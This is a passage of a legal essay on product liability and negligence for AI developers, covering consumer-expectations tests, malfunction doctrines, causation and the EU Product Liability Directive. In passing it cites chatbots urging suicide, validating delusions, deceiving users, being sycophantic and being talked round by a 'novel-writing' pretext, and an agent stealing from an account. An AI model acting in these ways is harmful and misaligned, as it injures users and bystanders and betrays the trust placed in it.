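Defenders can reply that a missing test matters only because of what it would have changed. If better testing would have led the developer to add a filter, the plaintiff can propose the filter as her alternative design without proving anything about the testing. This argument works for many chatbot cases, including the health chatbot with 40 harmful replies. It fails when the only sensible response to the test would have been to keep the model private, because the problem of category liability then returns.

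Another reply is that looking at the product is an advantage. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey point out that the design test depends on outcomes, so a court can apply it without reconstructing how the system reached its decision. Sharkey adds that lawsuits reveal information about new risks before regulators know enough to write good rules. She compares AI with fracking, whose dangers were poorly understood when companies began using it.

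Plaintiffs can usually plead negligence as well, and then the jury does hear about the process. California's instruction on negligence for products, CACI (2003) No. 1221, has jurors balance the risks that the maker knew or should have known about against the burden of reducing them. The words "should have known" bring in the duty to inspect or test. Ramakrishnan responds that the same jury hears both claims together and may let its view of the design claim influence its decision on negligence. Courts sometimes make this worse. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeal court held that if the design of a Chevrolet Blazer was not defective, the company could not have designed it negligently.

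*Lambert* was about negligent design, though, and a claim that a developer hired too few reviewers isn't about design. A careful judge could tell jurors that a sound model doesn't excuse poor supervision, and have them answer separate questions about each. That would answer much of the objection while keeping the design test.

The two sides are also closer than they seem. Ramakrishnan is open to reforming product liability instead of excluding AI from it. Abraham and Sharkey think that treating every kind of AI as a product would usually be unworkable, and they want different rules for different uses. Under either position, a court could apply the risk-utility test to a chatbot's missing filter and negligence to the employees who should have read the alerts.

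## The consumer expectations test

In some states, a plaintiff can use the consumer expectations test, under which a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Jurors can often decide that from the accident itself, so the plaintiff suing over the health chatbot could do without the expert, safer design and 20,000 simulated conversations she needed under the risk-utility test.

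The test comes from a comment to section 402A, the Second Restatement's strict liability rule. Under that comment, a product is "unreasonably dangerous" if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer with "the ordinary knowledge common to the community" would expect. According to the Supreme Court of California in *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (1994), the test's original purpose was to protect sellers of products such as butter and liquor, whose health risks everybody knows about.

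### Which states keep it

Many early cases under section 402A involved manufacturing defects, where the test is easy to apply because consumers do not expect a bottle to break in the hand. Courts had more trouble applying it to designs, and the Third Restatement reduced consumer expectations to one factor in weighing risk against utility.

Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, finds that only seven states still use the classic test: Idaho, Kansas, Nebraska, Nevada, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Vermont. Masterman and Viscusi (2020), in *The Specific Consumer Expectations Test for Product Defects*, had counted fifteen that used consumer expectations alone. Much of the gap comes from classification. Courts in four of those fifteen states read jurors the expectations test but also make the plaintiff prove a safer design, and Clune lists those states separately. But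 Wisconsin's legislature did replace the test with risk-utility. Several other states let a plaintiff choose either test, and California, Arizona, Colorado and Florida allow the expectations test only in suitable cases.

The California Supreme Court drew that limit in *Soule*. Terri Soule's ankles broke in 1984 when another car hit her Camaro near the left front wheel. She claimed that the wheel had collapsed backwards and smashed the floor into her feet, and a jury awarded her $1.65 million. The court held that the trial judge should not have told jurors to consider what consumers expect, because ordinary drivers have no idea how a car's frame should behave in a collision like that one. Soule kept her award despite the error, because both sides had argued the case as an engineering dispute anyway. The court reserved the test for failures that violate "minimum safety assumptions" drawn from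 users' everyday experience, such as a car exploding while idling at a stoplight.

Even a very complicated product can therefore fail the test if the failure is simple enough. Courts disagree about which failures are simple enough. In *Pruitt v. General Motors Corp* (1999), the trial judge refused to instruct jurors on the expectations test in an air bag case. In *McCabe v. American Honda*, a California appeal court held that the test might apply to an air bag's performance in a frontal crash, depending on disputed facts about the collision.

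Florida has been more receptive to the test. William Aubin supervised construction in Sarasota in the early 1970s and breathed dust from drywall products containing Union Carbide's asbestos. He later developed mesothelioma, an incurable cancer. An appeal court applied the Third Restatement and overturned the verdict in his favor, but in *Aubin v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2015) the Supreme Court of Florida kept the expectations test and restored his judgment of about $6.6 million. The court objected that the Third Restatement makes plaintiffs prove more in strict liability than in negligence. It also worried that the maker of a novel product could escape liability because no alternative design existed. Under *Aubin*, either side may offer evidence about alternative designs, but the plaintiff doesn't have to.

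A lower Florida court has since narrowed *Aubin*. In *Cavanaugh v. Stryker*, a case about a medical device, the trial judge gave jurors only the risk-utility test, and the appeal court accepted that, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2020). Clune says that the decision overruled *Aubin*, but a lower court can't overrule its state's supreme court. It is safer to read the case as an exception for complex devices that patients don't buy and that companies don't advertise to them. People choose ChatGPT for themselves, so Winters can argue that the exception doesn't affect his recliner case.

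### Performance instead of design choices

The test suits learned systems because jurors judge what the product did, so the plaintiff need not find the reward signal or the batch of training data that made the model dangerous. *Barker*, the loader case, expressly allowed plaintiffs to prove a defect by circumstantial evidence even if the accident made the specific flaw impossible to identify. The failure must still result from the design, but a tendency in the model's weights meets that condition.

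The test can also spare a plaintiff the cost of an expert. In a 1982 California case, a bus passenger thrown from her seat in a sharp turn called no expert. She showed photographs of the interior, with no grab bar within easy reach of her seat, and the court held that this was enough evidence of a defect to go to a jury. Where the test applies, under *Soule*, the maker cannot respond with expert evidence that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This gives plaintiffs a large advantage against a developer that holds most of the data.

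Jurors don't need to understand machine learning to decide that a chatbot is less safe than people expect if it encourages a user to commit suicide. A California appeal court reasoned similarly in 1985 about a dockboard, a spring-loaded bridge between a loading dock and a truck, which flew apart and injured a worker. Even a juror who had never seen a dockboard could tell that its users don't expect it to fly apart.

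The developer's best defense is probably that a chatbot's output is speech. Bexis (2025), writing on a blog about drug and device litigation, reads *Garcia* as ruling out product liability claims about a chatbot's expressive output. If other judges adopt that reading, the test loses much of its advantage against chatbots, which is that jurors can look only at the output. A plaintiff may then have to identify a design feature after all.

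The case against the maker of a diagnostic tool is much weaker if the tool errs at its published rate. Suppose the maker tells hospitals that the tool misses 5 per cent of cancers, and it misses Ms Lee's. She didn't expect that, but a doctor who had read the figure would expect the tool to miss some patients' cancers. In a 1986 case about breast implants, a patient testified that she had believed they would last a lifetime without leaking. Her surgeon and another expert said that failures were to be expected, and she lost on this test.

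Ms Lee would have a stronger case if the tool missed more cancers than the maker said. If it missed 12 of the hospital's last 100, the published rate is hard to believe, because a tool with a true miss rate of 5 per cent would miss that many or more only about 0.4 per cent of the time. She might also win if any radiologist would have spotted her tumour. A doctor told to expect 5 per cent errors may reasonably assume that the tool misses only difficult cases, and an average doesn't show whether it misses easy ones too.

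A car that drives itself into a stationary truck in clear daylight looks like a simple failure. Most jurors drive and know that an attentive person would have braked. Plaintiffs have already made this argument against Tesla. If the car instead hits a cyclist half hidden by glare, and experts disagree about what its sensors could detect, the case is more like *Soule*.

The truck also shows what jurors miss when they ignore risks and benefits. Suppose automated cars kill 40 people over a distance where human drivers would have killed 100, but five of the 40 die in crashes that any attentive driver would have avoided. The maker may be liable for those five deaths, and the 60 lives saved are no defence. That isn't necessarily unfair, since the lives saved elsewhere don't help the five families. But a rule that also made the maker pay automatically for the other 35 deaths might discourage it from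 selling the safer car.

The test is least suited to bystanders. Section 402A's comment refers to the consumer who "purchases" the product, and a pedestrian hit by the car hasn't purchased it. Clune reports that some courts extend the test to bystanders while others bring in risk-utility factors. Whose expectations count may not matter in the pedestrian's case, because passengers and pedestrians both expect cars to stop for people. But it decides the case if a chatbot coaches a man through poisoning his neighbour. The man got what he wanted from the product, whereas the neighbour, if she had ever thought about it, would have expected companies not to sell such a thing.

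### Where expectations come from

Very few people have a considered view about how often a chatbot should give dangerous advice, so courts need another source for the expectation. Much of it comes from the makers themselves. In *Aubin*, the court stressed that a manufacturer creates a product's image and uses it to attract buyers, so it is fair to hold the manufacturer to the resulting expectations. Nevada's highest court has likewise let jurors compare a car's performance with what its advertising, instructions and warnings led people to expect.

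A product's name can shape consumers' expectations, as advertising does. A company that calls its chatbot a doctor or a therapist invites comparison with one, despite any disclaimer in the small print, and a driving system's name may suggest that it needs no supervision. Even without such a name, people base their expectations on what a human would do. They expect a car to notice a truck because a driver would. Someone who gets fluent, sympathetic answers from a chatbot may assume that it knows when to send them to hospital, though fluency is poor evidence of that.

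Consumer expectations change with experience. In a 1985 case about toxic shock syndrome, a California court held that a woman who fell ill in 1980, before the danger was generally known, had every right to expect that tampons wouldn't make her seriously ill. A later victim who knew about the syndrome would have had a weaker claim. Similarly, the first people hurt by a chatbot's confident but false medical advice may have a stronger case than people hurt after it became widely known that chatbots make things up, even if the model hasn't changed.

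### Geistfeld's perfection tax

Geistfeld, who leads the American Law Institute's AI project, thinks that AI gives courts a new reason to return to section 402A. His July 2026 article *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, summarised on The ALI Adviser, the Institute's blog, makes an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. The Third Restatement defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the maker's intended design, and extends the same idea to malfunctions.
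2. An air bag's maker intends it to inflate when certain physical triggers occur. If it does so and the passenger is hurt anyway, it has done what the maker intended, so it hasn't malfunctioned.
3. Developers typically code AI safeguards as goals, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". What the developer intends is the safe outcome itself.
4. Every harm that the safeguard was supposed to prevent is therefore a departure from the developer's intent, and counts as a malfunction.
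5. So the developer is strictly liable for every such failure, however careful it was and however unavoidable the failure.

Geistfeld calls the result a "perfection tax", because a developer that adds a safeguard becomes liable whenever the safeguard is less than perfect.

The health chatbot shows how the tax could work. Without its strict safeguard it gave 40 harmful replies, and with it only 10. Assume that each harmful reply injures one person, who sues. Without the safeguard, the victims have to prove a design defect, and suppose one in five succeeds:

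awards without the safeguard = 40 × 20% = 8

awards with the safeguard = 10 × 100% = 10

The developer has prevented three quarters of the injuries but pays two more awards than it would have without the safeguard. This tax on the safeguard disappears if at least a quarter of the victims would have won without it. That many might well win if the safeguard was cheap and useful, since its absence would be good evidence of a design defect. The tax is more worrying when design defects are hard to prove, as they often are with learned systems.

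Step 3 is open to doubt. A developer that sets a filter to catch 90 per cent of harmful replies, because a stricter setting would block too many good ones, knows and accepts that the filter will miss the rest. Arguably, the developer intended a filter that catches 90 per cent, so a single miss doesn't depart from the intended design. Courts don't treat air bag makers' hope that passengers will survive as the design specification. Geistfeld's reading is more plausible when a company tells the public that its model won't produce something at all. His argument is better read as a warning about how courts might apply the Third Restatement than as proof that they must do so.

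His solution is to treat section 402A as a kind of warranty imposed by tort law. Jurors would ask whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers expect, whatever the developer intended. Consumers who have been adequately warned of the inherent dangers don't expect perfection, so one harmful reply or one crash isn't automatically a malfunction. Unlike an ordinary contract warranty, this one binds the seller despite any disclaimer, and the victim need not have bought anything from the defendant. A developer could lower expectations by telling people what its model gets wrong, but couldn't avoid liability by announcing that it accepts none.

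### The specific consumer expectations test

Masterman and Viscusi would narrow the test instead. A product would fail only if it, or one of its components, increased a particular risk that consumers expected it to reduce, or caused harm of the same kind as a particular benefit they expected. An air bag that explodes without an accident would fail. Cigarettes that cause lung cancer would pass, because people don't smoke to protect their lungs. Courts would use the risk-utility test for everything else. The advantage is that jurors need to know only whether people expected a risk to go up or down, not by how much.

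This would remove most of the perfection tax. A filter that misses a harmful reply has failed to help, but it hasn't made the reply any worse. That differs from a crisis feature that encourages suicidal users to die when it is supposed to direct them to help.

Ms Lee's case is harder to classify. If her doctor would have seen the tumour without the tool but trusted the tool's result, then the tool increased her risk of a missed cancer. But it may reduce that risk for patients as a group. Many learned systems help on average and do harm in particular cases, so courts would have to decide which comparison counts. If harm to one patient is enough, the perfection tax largely returns, but if only the average counts, courts would excuse some very strange failures.

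Masterman and Viscusi support their proposal with an experiment in which people chose among risky products and then set penalties for makers of defective ones. When choosing, participants were willing to accept the risk that a product would do the opposite of its job. After somebody else was injured, they wanted substantially heavier penalties for that kind of defect than for others. Masterman and Viscusi take this as evidence that their test matches what consumers care about. It could also be hindsight, since participants punished companies for a kind of risk they had been willing to take themselves.

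### Vague standards, low expectations and warnings

General Motors told the court in *Soule* that the test was "unworkable" and depended on the unstable opinions of people who know little about engineering. Masterman and Viscusi similarly argue that nobody has beliefs about the risks of all 30,000 parts in a car. The court replied that people have legitimate expectations about minimum safety, and Clune argues that jurors handle equally technical evidence in other trials. These replies are convincing for a chatbot that encourages suicide, but much less so for one that gives slightly bad advice about a fever, where two juries could easily disagree and a developer couldn't predict either verdict. *Soule*'s limit on the test would send most cases like that to the risk-utility test.

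Another problem is that a product can pass the test because people expect it to be bad. A federal court in Tennessee rejected the claim of a man who had put his hand into a 200-ton metal press, because the danger was obvious. Tobacco companies have sometimes asked courts to apply the test. If people come to expect chatbots to deceive them routinely, a deceptive chatbot may meet their expectations even though an inexpensive change to its training would have made it honest. California avoids this result by letting a plaintiff win under the risk-utility test even if the product was as safe as consumers expected. In a state with only the classic test, the plaintiff would have to rely on negligence or a failure to warn.

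Warnings can have the same effect as a bad reputation, and a developer can write them whenever it likes. A Washington court found a baby walker's warnings sufficient after a baby in the walker pulled a kettle down by its cord. The walker came with instructions to keep it away from hot appliances and never to leave a child unattended. A developer could similarly warn that its chatbot may give dangerous advice on any subject. Kansas, at least, doesn't treat a warning label as a complete defence.

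Geistfeld's version partly protects against this, because the warning must be adequate and concern inherent dangers. A man with chest pain learns very little from a general notice that the chatbot "can make mistakes", and a danger that the developer could cheaply remove is hardly inherent. But a court has to ask whether a safer design was available before it can decide which dangers are inherent, so the plaintiff may need her expert again.

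Children and bystanders pose a further difficulty for the test. When a cigarette lighter burned a three-year-old in New Hampshire, the classic test would have barred the claim, because courts there judged the danger from the parents' point of view and any adult knows that lighters burn. The state's highest court sent the case back for a risk-utility analysis instead. Similarly, a chatbot's warning may mean little to a 14-year-old, and a pedestrian will not have seen the warnings in a car's manual.

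## Proving breach, defect and causation when the output cannot be explained

A plaintiff may have a full transcript of what a chatbot told her and still be unable to prove her case. In negligence she needs evidence that the developer was careless, and in product liability that the model was defective. A negligence plaintiff must also show that the developer's carelessness, and not just its model, caused her injury, which can be the hardest part even when everyone agrees that the developer was careless. Judges have well-established rules for inferring carelessness or a defect from an accident, but their rulings on causation are less predictable.

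### Inferring carelessness or a defect from an accident

The rule of res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", lets a court treat an accident as evidence of negligence. In the classic example, an English case of 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He didn't know what anyone upstairs had done wrong, but barrels don't usually fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless, so the court accepted the fall as evidence of negligence. Gladys Escola used the same rule against the Coca-Cola bottler.

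Ramakrishnan compares two American versions of res ipsa loquitur. Under the older one, the defendant must have had exclusive control of the thing that caused the injury. That test helps little with AI, because a company that runs a model on its own computers controls it whether or not the company was careful. The Third Restatement's version, which fits better, lets a jury infer negligence if this type of accident "ordinarily happens as a result of the negligence" of the class of people or companies to which the defendant belongs.

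Product liability has a similar rule, the malfunction doctrine. In many states, a jury may infer a defect from an obvious failure without proof of the specific flaw. Suppose a new car's steering locks on a straight road and the wreck is too burnt to examine. The driver can win by ruling out other likely causes, such as a bad repair or his own driving, and he doesn't have to propose a better steering system. A chatbot's developer would instead blame what the user typed or changes a deployer made, because a chatbot running on the developer's own computers doesn't wear out and hasn't been repaired by a mechanic.

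These inferences normally affect only the burden of production, which is the plaintiff's duty to offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find in her favour. If she fails, the judge ends the case. Otherwise it goes to the jury, which can still decide that the developer was careful.

### A malfunction doctrine for negligence

Ramakrishnan proposes adding a malfunction doctrine to negligence law. A plaintiff who showed that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the question of breach to the jury without expert testimony or any other evidence of carelessness. He reasons that such behaviour strongly suggests that the developer either left out a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk or knew about the risk and released the model anyway.

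He also considers a stronger version, in which the judge tells jurors to find for the plaintiff unless the developer proves that it was careful. The difference would matter when the evidence is evenly balanced. A juror who thinks care and carelessness equally likely would find for the developer under the first version and for the plaintiff under the second.

Putting the doctrine in negligence would extend it to models that nobody sold. The doctrine would also help plaintiffs who can't find an expert witness. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading developers founded many of the independent groups that test models, and that some of these founders probably still own shares in those companies. The groups also depend on the developers for access to new models, and a group that testified against a developer could lose that access.

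One objection to letting plaintiffs rely on the malfunction alone is that they would investigate less. When a plaintiff has to prove a specific careless act, her lawyers dig through the company's records, and what they find can embarrass the company or alert regulators. Lawsuits have helped start car recalls this way. Ramakrishnan replies that it is unfair to make somebody with a good claim pay for an investigation that mainly benefits the public. He adds that plaintiffs have other reasons to investigate, because punitive damages depend on how badly the company behaved. The Raines, for example, allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google release. They would want to prove this even if a judge let them rely on the malfunction alone.

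### Where "clearly flawed" ends

The inference is only as good as the assumption that careless developers cause most of these incidents. Suppose that models from careless developers urge suicidal users to die ten times as often as models from careful ones, and that one in five conversations with suicidal users takes place on a careless developer's model. The proportion of incidents that involve a careless developer is then:

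(0.2 × 10) ÷ (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 71%

If careless developers handle only one conversation in twenty, the proportion falls to about 34 per cent, and the incident alone no longer makes carelessness more likely than not. The odds are even at one conversation in eleven. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because a model with hundreds of millions of users will eventually say something terrible however careful its developer was. The developer can therefore best rebut the inference by showing how rarely its model does this. Only the developer is likely to have that evidence, which is a good reason to require the developer to respond.

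Ramakrishnan suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. Under one, a model malfunctions if it does something that would be seriously unlawful and injurious for a person to do, such as a crime. Under the other, it malfunctions if it violates a clear safety expectation of its user or of third parties. They give different answers in some cases:

| What the model does | Seriously unlawful for a person? | Violates a clear safety expectation? |
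|---|---|---|
| Urges a suicidal user to die | Yes, in many states | Yes |
| Steals from a stranger's account while running an errand | Yes | Yes |
| Agrees with a psychotic user that his mother is poisoning him | Usually not | Yes, if his illness is obvious from the conversation |
| Tells a sick man to stay in his recliner | No, unless this counts as practising medicine without a licence | Hard to say, since rest is often good advice |
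| Gives an accurate lethal dose to a suicidal user who claims to be a nurse | Probably not | Hard to say |
| Misses a tumour, as its maker warns it will in 5 per cent of cases | No | No |

Ramakrishnan thinks both definitions cover a model that validates a user's clearly delusional belief that his family wants to murder him, if the user then kills somebody. The first doesn't obviously cover this case, because a friend who foolishly agreed with the man would rarely have committed a crime. The second easily covers it, but it resembles the consumer expectations test and is just as vague.

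Medical malpractice law suggests a workable limit. If a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient, jurors can infer negligence without an expert. If the patient dies during a risky operation, jurors usually need one, because patients can die in such operations even when the surgeon is careful. Likewise, a model's behaviour is clearly flawed if an ordinary juror can see from the conversation that the answer was wrong. By that test, a model that urges suicide has malfunctioned, but Winters would probably need a doctor to explain why somebody with his symptoms shouldn't have stayed in the recliner.

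Users can complicate even the obvious cases. If a man spends three hours persuading a chatbot that he is writing a novel, and it then writes a speech in favour of suicide, the speech looks much less like a malfunction. But if the same trick works in one message and has been publicly known for a year, the developer's failure to block it looks careless.

### A skipped test and a 45 per cent chance

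When jurors infer carelessness in a case like that of the falling barrel, they normally infer causation too, because the carelessness they infer is whatever made the barrel fall. A plaintiff who relies on a malfunction can ask for the same inference. But a plaintiff who accuses the developer of a specific lapse has to show that this lapse caused the harm.

Suppose a developer carelessly skips a safety test, and its chatbot then gives a man advice that injures him. The experts agree on three figures. The test had a 70 per cent chance of revealing the fault. If it had, the developer had an 80 per cent chance of producing a fix. The fix would have made this kind of advice 80 per cent less common, so it had an 80 per cent chance of preventing the injury. The chance that the test would have saved him is:

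70% × 80% × 80% ≈ 45%

The claimant loses because he has to show that the lapse more likely than not caused his injury. Each step on its own is more likely than not, so jurors who considered the steps one at a time might well find for him by mistake. If the test had been slightly better, with an 80 per cent chance of revealing the fault, the combined probability would have been 51 per cent and he would have recovered full damages.

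This all-or-nothing result works poorly when one fault injures many people. If 100 people suffer the same injury in the same circumstances, the skipped test caused about 45 of the injuries, but the developer pays for none. In many states, a patient who lost a 45 per cent chance of survival because of a late diagnosis can recover damages for that lost chance, but courts have mostly limited such recovery to medical malpractice.

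The man has two ways to improve his odds. He can argue that a careful developer that found the fault and couldn't fix it would have kept the model back. If so, the 20 per cent of cases without a fix would also have ended without an injury:

70% × (80% × 80% + 20%) ≈ 59%

This assumes that he wouldn't have got the same advice from an older model or a rival's.

His expert can also check the 70 per cent, the figure that looked most like guesswork, by running the skipped test now. This is possible only if the developer still has the old weights and gives the expert access to them. If the test reveals the fault, the figure rises to nearly 100 per cent, which brings his original calculation to about 64 per cent. If it doesn't, he has probably lost.

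The man must also prove that the advice caused his injury. If there is a one in five chance that he would have suffered the same harm anyway, his 59 per cent falls to 47 per cent and he loses again.

### How courts relax the rules on causation

Weil thinks negligence claims against AI developers will often fail on causation. In Ramakrishnan's account of Weil's argument, a plaintiff who proves that the developer did too little testing must still connect the missing test to the harmful answer. Nobody can trace that connection through the model's weights. Weil concludes that developers should be strictly liable, so that the plaintiff has to prove only that the model injured her. The man who received the bad advice would then win easily, because he would have to prove only that the advice caused his injury, and the chance that it did is 80 per cent.

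Ramakrishnan replies that judges have faced this difficulty before and have usually made allowances for it. In failure-to-warn cases, it is hard to prove that someone would have obeyed a warning she never received. Many courts therefore presume that she would have obeyed it unless the defendant shows otherwise (the heeding presumption). Winters could use this presumption in his own failure-to-warn claim, though OpenAI might answer that he ignored the warnings it did give.

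*Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) is closer to the skipped test. Because of a mistake at a Navy hospital, Patricia Zuchowicz took twice the maximum dose of a drug and developed a fatal lung disease. Her side had to show that the overdose caused the disease, and not simply the drug, since a normal dose might also have caused it. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it increases the chance of a particular type of accident, and that accident happens, a court or jury may find that the negligence caused it. A developer's failure to test is negligent because it increases the chance that a dangerous fault will reach users, so a user injured by such a fault can make the same argument.

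In some cases courts have gone further and made the defendant disprove causation. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), which Ramakrishnan cites, a father and son drowned in a California motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw what happened. A lifeguard would have been a witness as well as a rescuer, so the motel's lapse had deprived the family of evidence. The court required the motel to prove that its lapse hadn't caused the deaths. A developer that skips a test has similarly failed to create the best evidence of what the test would have shown, so it is fair to resolve some of the doubt against the developer.

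Judges also have a practical reason to be lenient. Juries usually return a single verdict covering both breach and causation, so strong evidence of carelessness tends to make them more willing to accept weak evidence of causation. Ramakrishnan expects this to happen when it is uncertain how a chatbot affected a child with an existing mental illness.

His reply shows that opacity doesn't defeat every negligence claim, but it doesn't fully answer Weil. The heeding presumption and *Haft* substitute for evidence that nobody has. They are harder to justify when good evidence puts the chance that carelessness caused the injury at 45 per cent, because a court that allowed the claim would make the developer pay for harm its carelessness probably didn't cause. Judges also vary in leniency, and Ramakrishnan himself describes Calabresi's version of the rule as possibly more generous to plaintiffs than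 most.

### Weil's case for strict liability

Strict liability already applies to some activities. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Anyone hurt by the rubble or the tiger can recover damages, even if the person responsible took reasonable precautions. Weil would treat the development of frontier AI in much the same way.

A court would first have to find that developing such models is "abnormally dangerous". Under the Third Restatement, that means the activity creates a highly significant risk even when everybody takes reasonable care, and isn't in common usage. Only a few companies can afford to train the most powerful models, which supports Weil on common usage. Ramakrishnan answers that dangerous abilities spread quickly. He cites an April 2026 prediction by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that openly available Chinese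 models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. Ramakrishnan also doubts that courts could draw a clear line. If the ability to attack a power grid without human help is abnormally dangerous, a judge would still have to decide whether the ability to find mistakes in complicated code is too, and then the ability to find them in simple code.

Legislatures could avoid these difficulties by enacting strict liability. Victims would no longer have to prove carelessness or connect a particular lapse to their injuries. Developers deciding how widely to release a model would have to count the cost of every injury, including those that no reasonable precaution would have prevented.

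The main drawback of a strict liability rule is that developers would pay for the harm their models do to strangers without being paid for most of the good. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company that publishes the weights of a model skilled at finding security flaws. Criminals might use it for some attacks, while far more people use it to repair their systems. In negligence, a jury can weigh the attacks against the repairs. Under strict liability, the company pays for the attacks regardless of the repairs, and so may not publish the weights.

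Strict liability also works badly when a disaster would cause more damage than the developer could pay for. A developer worth less than $1 trillion might have two ways to release a model, each with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. The damage would be $1 trillion with the cautious release and $5 trillion with the more profitable one. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything it owns in either catastrophe, so it has no financial reason to be cautious. Negligence law can give it one, as it could for the developer with $5 billion in assets. Ramakrishnan adds that the company's lawyers lose influence under strict liability, because they can no longer tell its managers that good testing may save the company.

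In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil proposes to address the insolvency problem by changing the law so that people can sue over disasters that are "nearly catastrophic". The developer would pay extra damages for a small accident that could easily have been an enormous one, while it still had the money. This would restore its reason to prefer the cautious release only if warning accidents happen first and jurors can estimate how bad things might have been, and both conditions are doubtful.

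Strict liability may also encourage developers to release models in ways that hide causation. If a criminal uses a model on the developer's own computers, the developer will probably have logs of it, but if he downloads the weights, his victims may never learn which model he used. That gives any developer a reason to publish its weights. In negligence, a reckless decision to publish counts against the developer, but under strict liability nothing offsets the advantage of being harder to trace.

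A narrower rule, strict liability for egregious malfunctions, avoids most of these problems. Ramakrishnan is open to it for malfunctions such as encouraging psychotic delusions, because these usually indicate negligence anyway and have little value to anyone. Courts would have to distinguish malfunctions from ordinary failures of a safeguard to avoid Geistfeld's perfection tax. The rule would help the man who received bad advice only if his chatbot's answer was egregious enough.

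Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, prefers to leave these questions to judges. He argues that statutes written for a new technology tend to arrive too early and favour established companies, while general common-law rules adapt. European lawmakers chose to legislate, but the law they passed covers products of every kind.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and sets out what member states' own laws must achieve. It covers products that companies first put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed that date from 9 December. Models released earlier stay under the old rules, and courts will have to decide when an updated model counts as a new product.

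The directive lists software as a product, so the American argument over whether it is one doesn't arise. Liability is strict, and a contract can't exclude it. The rules cover software that a company supplies free of charge, and software that it develops for its own use if it first uses the software commercially within the Union. They don't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Only individuals can claim, and they can do so for death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work at all.

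Claims over a chatbot's advice may still be difficult, because the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, exclude information from the meaning of "product". In 2021 the EU's highest court rejected a claim under the old rules by a woman who had followed a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours, when the writer had meant minutes. The court held that bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A developer will say that its chatbot's advice is no different. The injured person can reply that the newspaper only carried the advice, whereas the model's tendency to give bad advice is part of the software.

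A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is "entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. They assess the product's safety up to the moment it left the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can still send out updates has kept control. A developer therefore can't avoid liability by showing that its model was safe at launch and became dangerous through a later update, such as the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The same applies if the danger comes from the developer's failure to supply a necessary safety update. But a claimant can't prove a defect merely by pointing to a better product, so a rival's safer model counts for less than it might under the American risk-utility test.

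### Disclosure and presumptions

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes each easier to prove. Suppose a developer releases a chatbot model in 2027, and a man in Budapest follows its advice to stay in a chair and suffers an embolism. If he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, such as the conversation and his medical records, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order has to be necessary and proportionate. The judge can protect trade secrets and require the developer to present technical material in an understandable form.

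The court must presume that the model was defective if any of these is true:

- The developer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The model breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

The last of these resembles the American malfunction doctrine, and courts will have the same trouble deciding what counts as an obvious malfunction. Once the man has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused his injury if the injury is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Sitting still for too long is a known cause of blood clots.

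Another presumption applies if the man faces "excessive difficulties" in proving a defect or causation, especially because of technical complexity. He then need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and the court must presume it. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* says that a claimant has only to argue that the difficulties exist, and that someone injured by an AI system shouldn't have to explain how it works. Freshfields' *Product risks today* objects that courts may use this presumption to avoid hearing difficult evidence, and that "likely" is an unusually low standard. The objection has some force, because the directive doesn't specify what probability counts as "likely".

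The developer may rebut any of these presumptions. It may not be able to explain the answer any better than the man can, but it can test how the model responds to similar conversations or offer medical evidence that something else caused the clot. The man does not have to prove that the developer skipped a test, so the calculation that came to 45 per cent isn't needed.

### The state-of-knowledge defence

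A developer isn't liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while it controlled the product. The standard is objective, so ignorance of published research is no excuse. A developer might have used this defence for emergent misalignment before researchers described it in 2025, but would struggle to use it for a model released in 2027.

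As in negligence, the unpredictability of a particular answer doesn't help a developer if enough test conversations would have shown that the model often gives dangerous advice. Developers will have a better argument about behaviour that appears only in circumstances no known test could reproduce.

Member states may keep the defence or, within limits, drop it. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), a law firm's survey updated in August 2026, lists nine that have chosen to keep it, including Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Denmark. Finland's draft law leaves it out, as Finnish law has long done.

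### Which countries have adopted the rules

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to change their laws, and many will be late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve others had drafts. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

The Bundestag has since passed a law to modernise German product liability. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced the vote for 8 October, and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reports that the law passed that week. In Austria, the government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

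The delay matters because an injured person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. If her country misses the deadline, she has to rely on its existing law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows.

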